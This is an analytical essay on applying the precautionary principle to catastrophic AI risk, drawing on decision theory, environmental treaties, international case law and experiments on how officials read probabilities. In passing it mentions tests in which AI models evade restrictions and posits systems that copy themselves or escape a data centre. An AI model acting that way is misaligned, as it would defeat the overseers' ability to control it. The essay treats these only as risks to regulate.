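Suppose many gamblers each stake everything on every bet, with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises their average wealth by 20%, so after 20 bets the average is 38 times the starting sum. But about one gambler in 27,000 has over a million times the starting sum, and the rest have nothing.

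Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this reasoning to public policy. They define ruin as a loss from which recovery is impossible. An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time has a 63% chance of causing it within 10,000 repetitions and a 95% chance within 30,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it next time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

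They restrict this rule to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management because the damage from an accident is local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. By the same test, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice would not call for precaution, but a system that could copy itself across the internet might. The test can single out the wrong dangers, though. Sunstein thinks genetically modified crops now look like a badly outdated example of a danger that calls for maximin.

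The point about repetition is correct unless the danger shrinks quickly. If the first AI release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later release carried half the chance of the one before, the total chance would never reach 2 in 10,000. The argument therefore depends on whether safety research reduces the risk faster than new abilities increase it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can outweigh it. But if a pause has any chance of ending in ruin, its expected harm is infinite too, and comparing expected harms can't show which policy is worse.

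Their argument about scepticism is better. They say people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because wider uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. That is right if the doubt widens the range of forecasts without moving its centre, but it doesn't apply to someone who distrusts AI forecasts because they seem biased towards doom.

### When pausing is dangerous too

In the third row of the AI table, pausing lets a less careful developer take the lead. The worst outcome of a pause is now −1,100, so a government that follows maximin will proceed, even if a rival is very unlikely to take the lead. If both policies could end in extinction, their worst cases are equal and maximin ranks them equally, even if extinction is ten times as likely under one as under the other.

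The main objection to precaution, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* puts it, is that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Manson made the same objection to his catastrophe principle, since any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Pausing AI could be dangerous even without a rival. If AI would halve the death rate, as Jones assumed in one model, each year of delay would lead to tens of millions more deaths.

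People can even disagree about which choice is cautious. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and officials could add a chemical that might save it but would harm animals that drink there. Under maximin, they would leave the lake alone, because adding the chemical could harm the animals and still fail to save the lake. They would treat the lake under another rule, minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

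Defenders of precaution reply that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken small steps that were easy to reverse, such as requiring warning labels on products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that past precautions rarely did great harm, but a worldwide halt to advanced AI would be a much larger step.

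Steel's main reply is that a precaution must be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that supports it does not also count against it. It is efficient if it is the cheapest one that passes this test. To find a suitable version of the principle, a government first decides what level of safety it wants, then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

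Suppose a government applies the precautionary principle to prevent extinction. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough evidence against a policy, the principle counts against both proceeding with AI development and pausing it. The government could instead require a credible account of how each policy would lead to extinction, with experimental support for some of the steps. If such an account exists only for proceeding, the government can pause without contradicting the principle. If one also exists for a pause by one country, because a reckless rival is close behind, the government has to look for another remedy, such as a pause that both countries can verify.

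This answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis, but it doesn't settle how much precaution to take. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Munthe (2019) objects that Steel's efficiency test minimises the cost of a given degree of precaution without showing which degree to choose.

Reversibility offers some help with that choice, because officials who expect to learn more have a reason to prefer an option they can undo. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. It counts in favor of a pause, which a government can end, when the alternative risks extinction, which is irreversible. But the deaths of patients during a pause are also permanent, and a pause produces information only if researchers use the time to find out whether advanced AI is controllable.

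### The inconsistency results

A defender of precaution might give up maximin and compare how likely each policy is to cause a catastrophe. This requires only a ranking, such as "proceeding is more dangerous than pausing". In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson used two theorems to argue that such rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice. Stewart (2024) generalizes both theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

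The first theorem concerns a rule with two clauses. If one policy is more likely to end in catastrophe, reject it. If two policies are equally likely to, both are acceptable. Now compare two policies that each have a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| | Chance that a tenth of humanity dies | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9% | 1% |
| Policy Y | 1% | 9% |

The second clause makes both policies acceptable. But making a worse outcome less likely while holding everything else equal should make a policy better, so only X is acceptable. The two principles contradict each other. A defender can resolve the contradiction without giving up much by dropping the second clause, which was implausible anyway because some catastrophes are much worse than others.

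The second theorem is harder to dismiss because it uses a weaker rule. When two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes and neither chance is negligible, the rule excludes a policy that is sufficiently more likely to do so. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of extinction and will probably bring modest prosperity, while another has a 2% chance of extinction and will probably bring cures for most diseases. If doubling the risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the rule excludes the second policy, however valuable the cures are. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit could make the second policy acceptable has to reject the rule.

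Peterson's critics replied that people need precaution mainly when they can't compare all the probabilities or values, and that his proofs assumed they could. Stewart shows that the contradictions remain without that assumption. The second theorem requires only one pair of policies in which the riskier one is acceptable. A defender of precaution must therefore either deny that any benefit could ever justify a substantially higher chance of catastrophe, or stop treating precaution as an absolute rule.

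The second choice seems better, and Stewart describes one way to make it. The decision-maker starts with a range of probabilities, discards any policy that isn't best at some point in the range, and then chooses the remaining policy whose lowest expected value is highest. In the AI table, proceeding has a higher expected value than a general pause if the chance that AI is uncontrollable is below about 5.5%. With a range from the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, each policy is best at some point, so neither is discarded. Proceeding has an expected value of −120 at 20%, while pausing always gives 40, so the government should pause.

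If the range ended at 5%, proceeding would be best at every probability in the range, so the government should proceed. The government can therefore use this rule to decide even when people disagree about the probability, but whoever sets the upper end of the range has a great deal of influence. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and weighing other benefits afterwards. With the same payoffs, they would choose the general pause even if the chance of catastrophe were 0.12%.

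### One release or all of them

A precautionary rule can also lead to opposite conclusions depending on which decision it is applied to. Vredenburgh (2025) makes this point in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Suppose a government calls for restraint when an activity has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI model adds 0.05%. Each release is below the threshold, but a hundred releases together carry a risk of nearly 5%, so under the same rule the government should restrict the programme as a whole.

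Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't show which scope is right. Even someone who knows the total is close to the limit can say one more release makes no real difference, because the limit is vague. She expects politicians to consider releases one at a time, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

The ruin argument is a good reason to choose the wider scope, since people have to survive the whole series of releases. A government could act on this argument by setting a precautionary threshold. This is a limit, fixed in advance with a margin for ignorance, at which restraint begins without proof of harm. Like any limit on the risk of losing control, the threshold would have to cover all developers' releases together.

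Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends what he calls precautionary slippery slope arguments. In an ordinary slippery slope argument, someone opposes a first step because it makes a harmful later step more likely. An argument of this kind could connect the two scopes. If letting one AI system run its own safety tests would make it hard to refuse the next system, a government should count some of the later danger against the first decision. How much depends on how strongly the steps are linked, which people can investigate without knowing the probability of extinction.

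Cappelen and his co-authors thought that an accident was more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on powerful AI. Vredenburgh doubts that anyone can rely on this. The accident would have to be bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to end humanity. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a means to an end. And some dangers may give no such warning. Before the financial crisis, banks ran down their reserves for years, but they could still borrow from one another, so nothing failed badly enough to prompt stricter rules.

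### How much evidence is enough?

If a mere possibility is enough to justify precaution, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can demand a remedy. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is eternal. The usual reply is that a different god might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, one person could claim that pausing AI development will anger a future superintelligence, and another could claim that it will please one.

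Hopster notes that almost everyone who writes about precaution requires a realistic threat. The philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific arguments, including whether a hypothesis fits what we already know and whether it has precedents or close analogies. Turner and Hartzell warn against setting the standard too high, because the precautionary principle would then no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

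A minimum standard of evidence is useful because, below it, people can invent equally good stories for opposite policies and have no reason to prefer either one. Evidence can give them a reason. Tests in which AI models get round restrictions support part of a path to loss of control, and nothing comparable supports the angry superintelligence. Munthe thinks any such standard is arbitrary. He argues that if the size of the harm makes existential risk urgent, weak evidence is a strange reason to ignore it. But without a standard, people could justify opposite policies equally well. The same standard should apply to the dangers of pausing, so a government that fears a reckless rival should have evidence that the rival exists and could catch up.

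Precaution does not require a precise probability, but it does require some judgment of likelihood. As Sunstein observes, someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it at least a rough probability.

Responding to a realistic threat of extinction could still take unlimited time and money, which is the "black hole" in Munthe's title. One of his answers is to find an option that is good enough and treat spending beyond it as much harder to justify, though he admits that he can't define "good enough". He has slightly more confidence in a practical answer, setting end points and exit conditions before starting. People hesitate to begin a costly project with no end in sight, and once they have started, they keep finding reasons to continue. For example, a government could announce a two-year pause on the most capable models and list beforehand the test results that would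 end it early or extend it. The exact length would be somewhat arbitrary, but Munthe thinks that is acceptable if the limit makes people willing to act at all.

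## What could AI agreements borrow from precaution in environmental law?

Munthe's practical advice was to decide, before starting a precaution, when it will end. Governments have already written such rules into environmental treaties, along with lists of permitted activities and levels of harm that trigger action. An AI agreement could copy these provisions, whatever philosophers conclude about the principle behind them.

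### The wording of Principle 15

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The declaration isn't a treaty and isn't binding by itself, but its exact wording matters because diplomats and judges have reused it ever since.

In the first sentence of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states undertake to apply a precautionary "approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". The United States preferred "approach" to "principle" because "principle" sounded more like a binding rule. The phrase about capabilities lets poorer countries do less. In an AI agreement, the same phrase would put most of the burden on the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and could stop them.

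The second sentence covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The damage need only be one or the other, and extinction would be both. If there is such a threat, a government may not postpone action because it lacks "full scientific certainty", though, as Turner and Hartzell noted, it can still use other excuses. The sentence does not specify how much evidence is needed for a danger to count as a threat.

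Under Principle 15, the measures must also be "cost-effective". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that this differs from passing a cost-benefit test. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, whether or not the goal is worth the cost. A government can therefore follow the principle without putting a value on human survival. It still needs to know roughly which measures reduce the danger most, but analysts can sometimes rank safeguards correctly even when their estimate of the total risk is poor.

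Finally, the measures are meant to prevent "environmental degradation", so anyone who wants to apply the precautionary principle to AI has to explain why it should also cover other kinds of harm.

### A list of what may be dumped

Under the London Convention of 1972, governments banned the dumping of certain wastes at sea, such as mercury compounds, and allowed most others with a permit. A harmful substance that nobody had thought to list could therefore go into the sea. Article 4 of the *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*, usually called the London Protocol, instead prohibits dumping anything except the seven kinds of material listed in Annex 1, and requires a permit even for those. They include dredged mud, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships.

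Annex 2 bans the dumping of any waste that officials know too little about to assess its effects. An AI regulator with the same rule would refuse a permit whenever tests couldn't establish how a model would behave, which at present might mean refusing every frontier model. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

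The protocol also contains a milder arrangement, in which each country keeps an Action List that sets an upper level for harmful substances and, optionally, a lower one. Nobody may dump waste above the upper level unless treatment makes it acceptable. Waste below the lower level is of little concern, and waste between the two needs more detailed assessment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that sorts AI training in much the same way. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring.

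Other AI proposals resemble one of the two dumping lists. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples include AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons. This is the 1972 approach of banning the listed dangers and allowing the rest. It is easier to negotiate, but it does not cover dangers that nobody has listed.

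The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is closer to the 1996 approach. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Developers would have to show that the technology is safe, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. But the statement is only a couple of sentences long and doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists. Under the London Protocol, a national authority decides on each permit, using information that the annex sets out in detail. Without such a procedure, a prohibition could last forever, or end as soon as a government found enough scientists willing to support lifting it.

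Negotiators could also copy the way the protocol keeps its list in an annex, separate from the main rules. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the protocol came into force in March 2006, more than nine years after its adoption. In November 2006 the parties amended Annex 1 to allow carbon dioxide to be stored under the seabed, and the change took effect 100 days later. A 2009 amendment to the main text had still not come into force 15 years after its adoption. An AI treaty should therefore keep its technical limits in an annex.

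### Limits that trigger action

The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* covers fish that migrate long distances or live on both sides of the boundary between national waters and the high seas. Under Article 6, countries must decide in advance how much fishing is too much and what they will do if they exceed that level. Annex II calls these levels reference points. Managers aim for a target and must keep the risk of crossing a limit very low.

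Suppose a fish stock would weigh 1 million tonnes if nobody fished it. A very small stock has few fish to breed, and a full-sized one has no room to grow, so growth is fastest in between. In a simple model, a stock of B tonnes grows by 0.4 × B × (1 − B/1,000,000) tonnes a year. Growth peaks at 100,000 tonnes a year, when the stock weighs 500,000 tonnes. This is the maximum sustainable yield, and fleets could catch that amount, 20% of the stock, every year.

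Managers had often treated that yield as the target. But if biologists think there are 500,000 tonnes of fish when there are 400,000, the stock grows by only 96,000 tonnes. Fleets that catch 100,000 will shrink it, slowly at first and then faster. Annex II therefore treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield as a minimum standard for the limit, so that managers aim for a lower rate. The gap between target and limit leaves room for what managers don't know, which makes this a precautionary threshold.

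If a stock crosses its limit, countries must carry out the agreed response "without delay". When they have too little data to calculate reference points, they must set provisional ones, perhaps borrowed from a similar stock, and monitor the fishery more closely. For a new fishery, they must set cautious catch limits and keep them until they have enough data to judge whether the fishing is sustainable. They can then let the fishery grow gradually.

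There is decent evidence that such limits work when countries respect them. By around 2010, the Pacific bluefin tuna had fallen to about 2% of its unfished level. The countries that fish it cut their catches and aimed to restore it to 20% by 2034. It reached that level in 2021. The fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and his colleagues found in 2020 that fish stocks with regular scientific assessments were increasing on average. Regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard and had about half the abundance. Those regions also tend to have weaker enforcement and less money, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reference points.

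The system has failed with mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The governments that share the stock have generally accepted scientists' advice on the total catch, but they have not agreed how to divide it because none wanted to fish less. Each sets its own quota, and for most of the past 15 years the quotas have added up to more than the scientists advised. In 2025 the scientists recommended cutting the 2026 catch by 70%.

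AI companies' capability thresholds resemble reference points in fisheries law, since they also trigger agreed action. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them when it gets close. The rule for new fisheries is probably a better model. Following it, governments could cap the scale of AI training now, without knowing where the danger begins, and raise the cap as evidence of safety comes in.

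### Consent before import

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol* gives importing countries some control over imports of living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. It has been in force since September 2003, according to the American law firm Schiff Hardin (2021). Under a procedure called advance informed agreement, set out in Articles 7 to 10, the exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. Silence doesn't count as consent, and Article 10 allows the country to refuse even if the science is uncertain.

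The consent procedure has large exceptions. Crops meant for food, animal feed or processing go through a lighter procedure under Article 11, and organisms in transit are exempt. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all big exporters of farm crops, never became parties.

Prior consent would help a country keep out a foreign AI model until it had tested the model, but would do little about loss of control. Customs officers can stop a sack of seeds, but an AI system that escaped from a data centre could spread over the internet without anyone exporting it. Other countries would be in danger as soon as the developer trained the system, long before anyone offered it for sale. To protect them, an agreement would have to require their consent before training, and it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government giving other governments that veto.

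A duty to inform is more realistic. The Rio Declaration already includes two such duties. States should give prior notice of activities that may do significant environmental harm across a border (Principle 19) and immediately report emergencies that could affect their neighbours (Principle 18).

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is mostly of this kind. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called for countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read MPs part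 of the AI Security Institute's letter the same day. The institute called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement.

Principle 15 was written for that kind of uncertainty, but the compact as announced leaves out the parts of environmental law that force anyone to stop. It has no list, no trigger level and no rule about who must prove what. Some of these could still appear in the standards the institute is due to publish for discussion.

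| AI proposal | Closest environmental device | What the proposal lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | The 1972 list of banned wastes | A way to catch dangers not on the list |
| Superintelligence statement | The 1996 ban with exceptions | A body to judge when the conditions hold |
| Draft treaty with computing limits | Action List and catch limits | A direct measure of danger |
| Manchester Compact | Duties to notify and assess | A level at which development must stop |

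### What the courts have decided

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, while customary international law, which grows out of what states do and accept as legally required, binds nearly all countries. If precaution were a customary rule, a country could invoke it against an AI power that had signed no treaty. Judges have moved towards recognising precaution as customary law for almost 30 years but have not fully done so.

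The World Trade Organization has twice avoided deciding whether precaution is a general principle of international law. In a 1998 ruling on Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, its Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation", and that it didn't override the trade rules. Europe lost because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. In 2006 a panel considered Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. It noted that no international court had recognised precaution as a general or customary principle, and declined to settle the matter. It also didn't apply the Cartagena Protocol, because the complaining countries had not joined it.

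The International Court of Justice was also cautious in the Pulp Mills case of 2010. Argentina objected to pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share, and argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mills harmless. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the two countries' treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. This weakens the claim that existing law already makes AI developers prove safety. But the court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, even if nobody has yet proved harm.

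The strongest support came from a 2011 advisory opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. The chamber made precaution part of due diligence, the level of care a state owes when it supervises a risky activity. A sponsoring state fails in this duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence about their scope is insufficient. Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of International Tribunal*, thought the most significant passage was perhaps where the chamber saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, though a trend does not establish a customary rule. The mining regulations had also already included precaution, so the chamber was not imposing it on the industry from outside.

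In its 2024 opinion on climate change, the full tribunal held that states must apply the precautionary approach when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases. In its own climate opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide to interpreting states' other obligations and as one element of the due diligence they owe in preventing environmental harm. It did not declare precaution a free-standing customary rule.

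These rulings would be a good basis for a duty to assess AI risks and warn other countries about them, but a much weaker basis for a duty to stop. All the rulings that favour precaution also concern the environment, where states had accepted precaution in treaties.

### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues think existing law goes further. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, that it covers any grave and irreversible threat, and that many experts see AI as one. They also cite the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily and obliges it to protect them from dangerous activities by others. A state with AI developers on its territory would therefore have to license and supervise them, and would be responsible for harm they did abroad.

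The first difficulty is showing that a principle from environmental law applies to AI. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and food safety, rulings by European Union courts, and the Rio Declaration's concern for human beings. These show that states often choose precaution in other fields, but not that it applies in a field where they have made no such choice. Their own article cites the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded in 2007 that the general principle was confined to the environment.

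They also need precaution to require action, not just allow it. They admit that the exact meaning of precaution is unclear, and that on a weaker reading it only justifies restrictions. The weaker reading has better support. In a 2001 asbestos case, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted imports of AI systems could cite this ruling in its defence if another country complained, though after the beef case it would be wise to do a risk assessment first.

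The argument from the right to life is hard to apply to uncertain threats. In cases about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Druzin and colleagues prefer the guidance that the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2019, which covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorses precaution. But the guidance isn't binding, and it mentions precaution in connection with the environment and climate.

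One of their examples even weakens their argument. In a 2022 case they cite, the committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within five years could argue that there is less time, but would still have weaker evidence than the islanders, who could measure the rise in sea level.

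The European cases on dangerous activities involve hazards that engineers understood, such as a reservoir and a rubbish tip. Experts had warned the authorities about methane at the tip, near Istanbul, two years before an explosion there killed 39 people. Tests in which AI models evade restrictions are also a warning, but no one can trace how that behaviour would lead to extinction as an engineer can trace how methane leads to an explosion.

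Even if all this succeeded, someone would have to enforce the duty. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. They see an advantage in human rights bodies that can already hear complaints. But the United States doesn't allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. Governments also have wide discretion over how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what AI regulation should contain, so a state might satisfy the duty by requiring companies by law to publish their safety plans.

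Their article makes a good case that states may restrict AI before anyone proves it dangerous. It doesn't establish that they must.

### Why AI is harder than fish

Biologists' estimates of a fish stock can be badly wrong, but they at least share a unit, the tonne, while an AI system's ability to escape control has no agreed unit. Draft treaties use computing power because inspectors can measure it, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less of it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit that was safe at first would allow 32 times as much effective computing after five years. The limit would have to fall regularly, which is another reason to put it in an annex.

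Fisheries managers can also learn from crossing a limit, as they did with bluefin tuna, but a limit meant to prevent loss of control over AI has to be right, or very cautious, before anyone crosses it.

AI agreements also have less time. The Fish Stocks Agreement took more than six years to come into force, according to i-law, and the Cartagena Protocol took over three and a half. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models within a year. An AI agreement among a handful of countries could move faster than a treaty that needs dozens of ratifications, but it would have to include the right countries.

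The largest difference between environmental and AI agreements is how much a military exemption matters. The London Protocol exempts warships, although governments promise that their own vessels will act in keeping with its aims. This exemption does little to weaken the protocol, because dumping waste at sea gives a navy no advantage in war. The same exemption in an AI treaty would exclude some of the systems that states are most tempted to race to build. The Council of Europe's AI convention already leaves out national defence, and for civilian uses its Article 16 only requires countries to assess whether some of them call for a moratorium or a ban.

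The mackerel quotas show that countries will exceed a shared limit to catch a few more fish. They would be under far more pressure to exceed a limit on AI if they thought the winner of an AI race would gain a lasting military advantage. Arms control is a closer precedent here than environmental law. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines to the bans on chemical and biological weapons and landmines. A government that accepted a fisheries-style limit on AI training would also want inspectors in its rival's data centres, and would have to let the rival's inspectors into its own.

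## Does quantifying a catastrophe weaken the will to prevent it?

Rival governments will let inspectors into their data centres only if their leaders badly want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some critics think that treating the danger as a risk to measure and manage makes people less determined to prevent it. Their argument is partly about how institutions behave, which is hard to test. It is also about how people react to numbers and words, which psychologists have studied in experiments, though mostly with dangers other than AI.

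### Invoking danger, administering risk

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that misaligned AI could cause "catastrophic damage" and argued for pacing AI development. Six days later the company announced that outside evaluators would work inside it to test its models and safeguards. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, sees a wider habit of invoking danger and then administering risk. Britain's AI Security Institute describes an irreversible loss of control, then uses benchmarks to track the abilities that might lead to it. The Future of Life Institute calls the industry's handling of existential threats "entirely inadequate", then gives companies letter grades based on 37 indicators.

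Parra-Orlandoni draws on the sociologist Robert Castel, who described how modern institutions break a danger into abstract factors that they can measure and review. Moral questions tend to get lost in the process, such as who is to blame and what nobody should ever be allowed to do. A lower probability of disaster won't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to build a certain system, while people used to probabilities may hear a call for an absolute limit as prophecy.

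The essay doesn't recommend talking only about danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American governors quickly received broad emergency powers but took months to work out which businesses were essential and when the others could reopen. Talk of risk failed differently before the 2008 financial crisis, when each bank measured the risk to its own balance sheet and no regulator was responsible for the correlations between banks.

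In the banking example, regulators failed to act because no one was responsible for the most important measurement. More frightening language would not have fixed that, so the example supports a narrower criticism than the one about risk language in general. Letter grades for AI companies have a similar weakness, because a bad grade doesn't require anyone to act. A limit that stops a training run also uses numbers, but it is hard to see how it would weaken anyone's will. Even Anthropic's policy proposals, which Parra-Orlandoni counts as administration, would have the government block dangerous deployments.

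Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, by contrast, think risk language makes lasting cooperation between rivals easier. In the 25 American texts they coded, regulation came up with risk 66 times and with threat only 7 times. Risk was also about three times as common a topic, so it is fairer to compare rates. Regulation came up in 5.8% of the passages about risk and 1.8% of those about threats. The difference is still clear, but it only reflects which policies the writers mentioned, and the governments concerned may have acted differently.

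Neither side has tested its claim against what governments went on to do. The Rasmussen report on reactor safety provides an example for each side. Its comparison of nuclear accidents with meteorites encouraged complacency, but the same calculations also exposed weak check valves, which plant owners then dealt with.

### Officials who read numbers

American intelligence agencies have long worried that percentages make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to act on them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,458 members of the public. These participants read three imaginary proposals, for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some, chosen at random, read the chances in words such as "likely",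 and the rest read percentages. They then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials read only the hostage story.

Numbers lowered the public's support by 0.45 points on average. Among 199 officials, they lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised average willingness to wait for further information from 3.14 to 4.11. Among an earlier group of 208 officials, however, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

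I doubt that all of this caution came from the numbers themselves, because the two versions may not have described equally good missions. The numerical version of the hostage story gave a 35% chance of killing or wounding civilians, while the verbal version called this "unlikely". Friedman and his co-authors cite a review of earlier studies, which found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. By the same review, the verbal version implied about a 59% chance of a successful rescue, while the numerical version implied 52%. Readers of the verbal version saw the terms arranged in order on a scale, which may have narrowed the gap, but readers of the numerical version probably still got somewhat worse news.

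### Which choice is the risky one?

In all three stories somebody proposed a risky action, and the alternative was to wait. With AI, either development or restraint could be the proposed action. Suppose a company asks officials to approve a training run, and the officials' advisers put the chance of losing control at 5%. If the military results carry over, officials who see that number will be more reluctant to approve the run than officials who read "very unlikely", and they will ask for more tests.

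Now suppose the run has already started and the same officials are considering an emergency order to stop it. Here the order is the drastic step, and it might rest on a false alarm or let a rival take the lead. Officials who see these risks expressed as numbers may again want more information, but the run continues while they wait. The same psychological effect would favour restraint in the first case and development in the second.

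Nobody has run either version of the experiment. If the effect is real, it favors a permit system like the one for dumping waste at sea, where hesitation delays the hazard rather than the safeguard. It also matters why numbers make officials cautious, because wariness of numerical advice would lower support for a well-founded halt as readily as for a reckless release. Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether people had become wary in this way or had weighed the risks more carefully.

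### Officials who produce numbers

In a second experiment, the same 208 officials and another group from the public estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Officials who answered in percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from a list of seven phrases, mainly because their estimates were closer to 0% or 100%. Among the more accurate half of the participants, error scores did not differ significantly between numbers and words.

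A larger study suggests that numbers are less to blame for overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. But officials who used words were overconfident too, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. People can evidently be overconfident without using percentages, and using percentages makes overconfidence easier to detect.

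This overconfidence can also be partly corrected. Some officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants, and their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a real improvement for so little effort, but it is still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

Another of Friedman's results is useful to anyone who collects estimates of AI risk. He asked some officials for the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they totaled 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Asking only for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe may therefore push estimates up. Asking other people for the probability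 that it won't would be an easy way to check.

### Splitting a risk into parts

Risk assessors often have to divide one danger into many pathways. In 2023 Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported that this can make the danger seem less likely, which they called the unlikelihood effect. In all 13 of their experiments, people who saw a separate probability for each cause judged the outcome less likely than people who saw a single figure. According to *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* (Rady News, 2022), the effect also holds for good outcomes, where extra detail made people feel less likely to win.

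Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated one of these experiments with about 400 people. Everyone read that a flea bite had a 58% chance of causing an infection. Some also read a separate figure for each of seven kinds of flea, mostly around 8%, and on average they rated infection as less likely, by 0.70 standard deviations. But most people gave ratings close to 58% whichever version they read, while a minority gave very low ones. In an earlier run, people who explained their answers often revealed that they had missed the total or averaged the parts instead of adding them.

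A pie chart of the probabilities reduced the effect, and so did having people first solve a practice problem that required adding up percentages.

| Danger | How the total was split | Effect without help | Effect with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from flea bites | 58% into seven parts | 0.70 | 0.23 with a chart, 0.00 with practice |
| Immune damage from lack of vitamin B12 | 96% into 21 parts | 1.39 | 0.87 with a chart |
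| Inflammation from pollen | 86% into 46% and 40% | 0.85 | 0.37 with practice |

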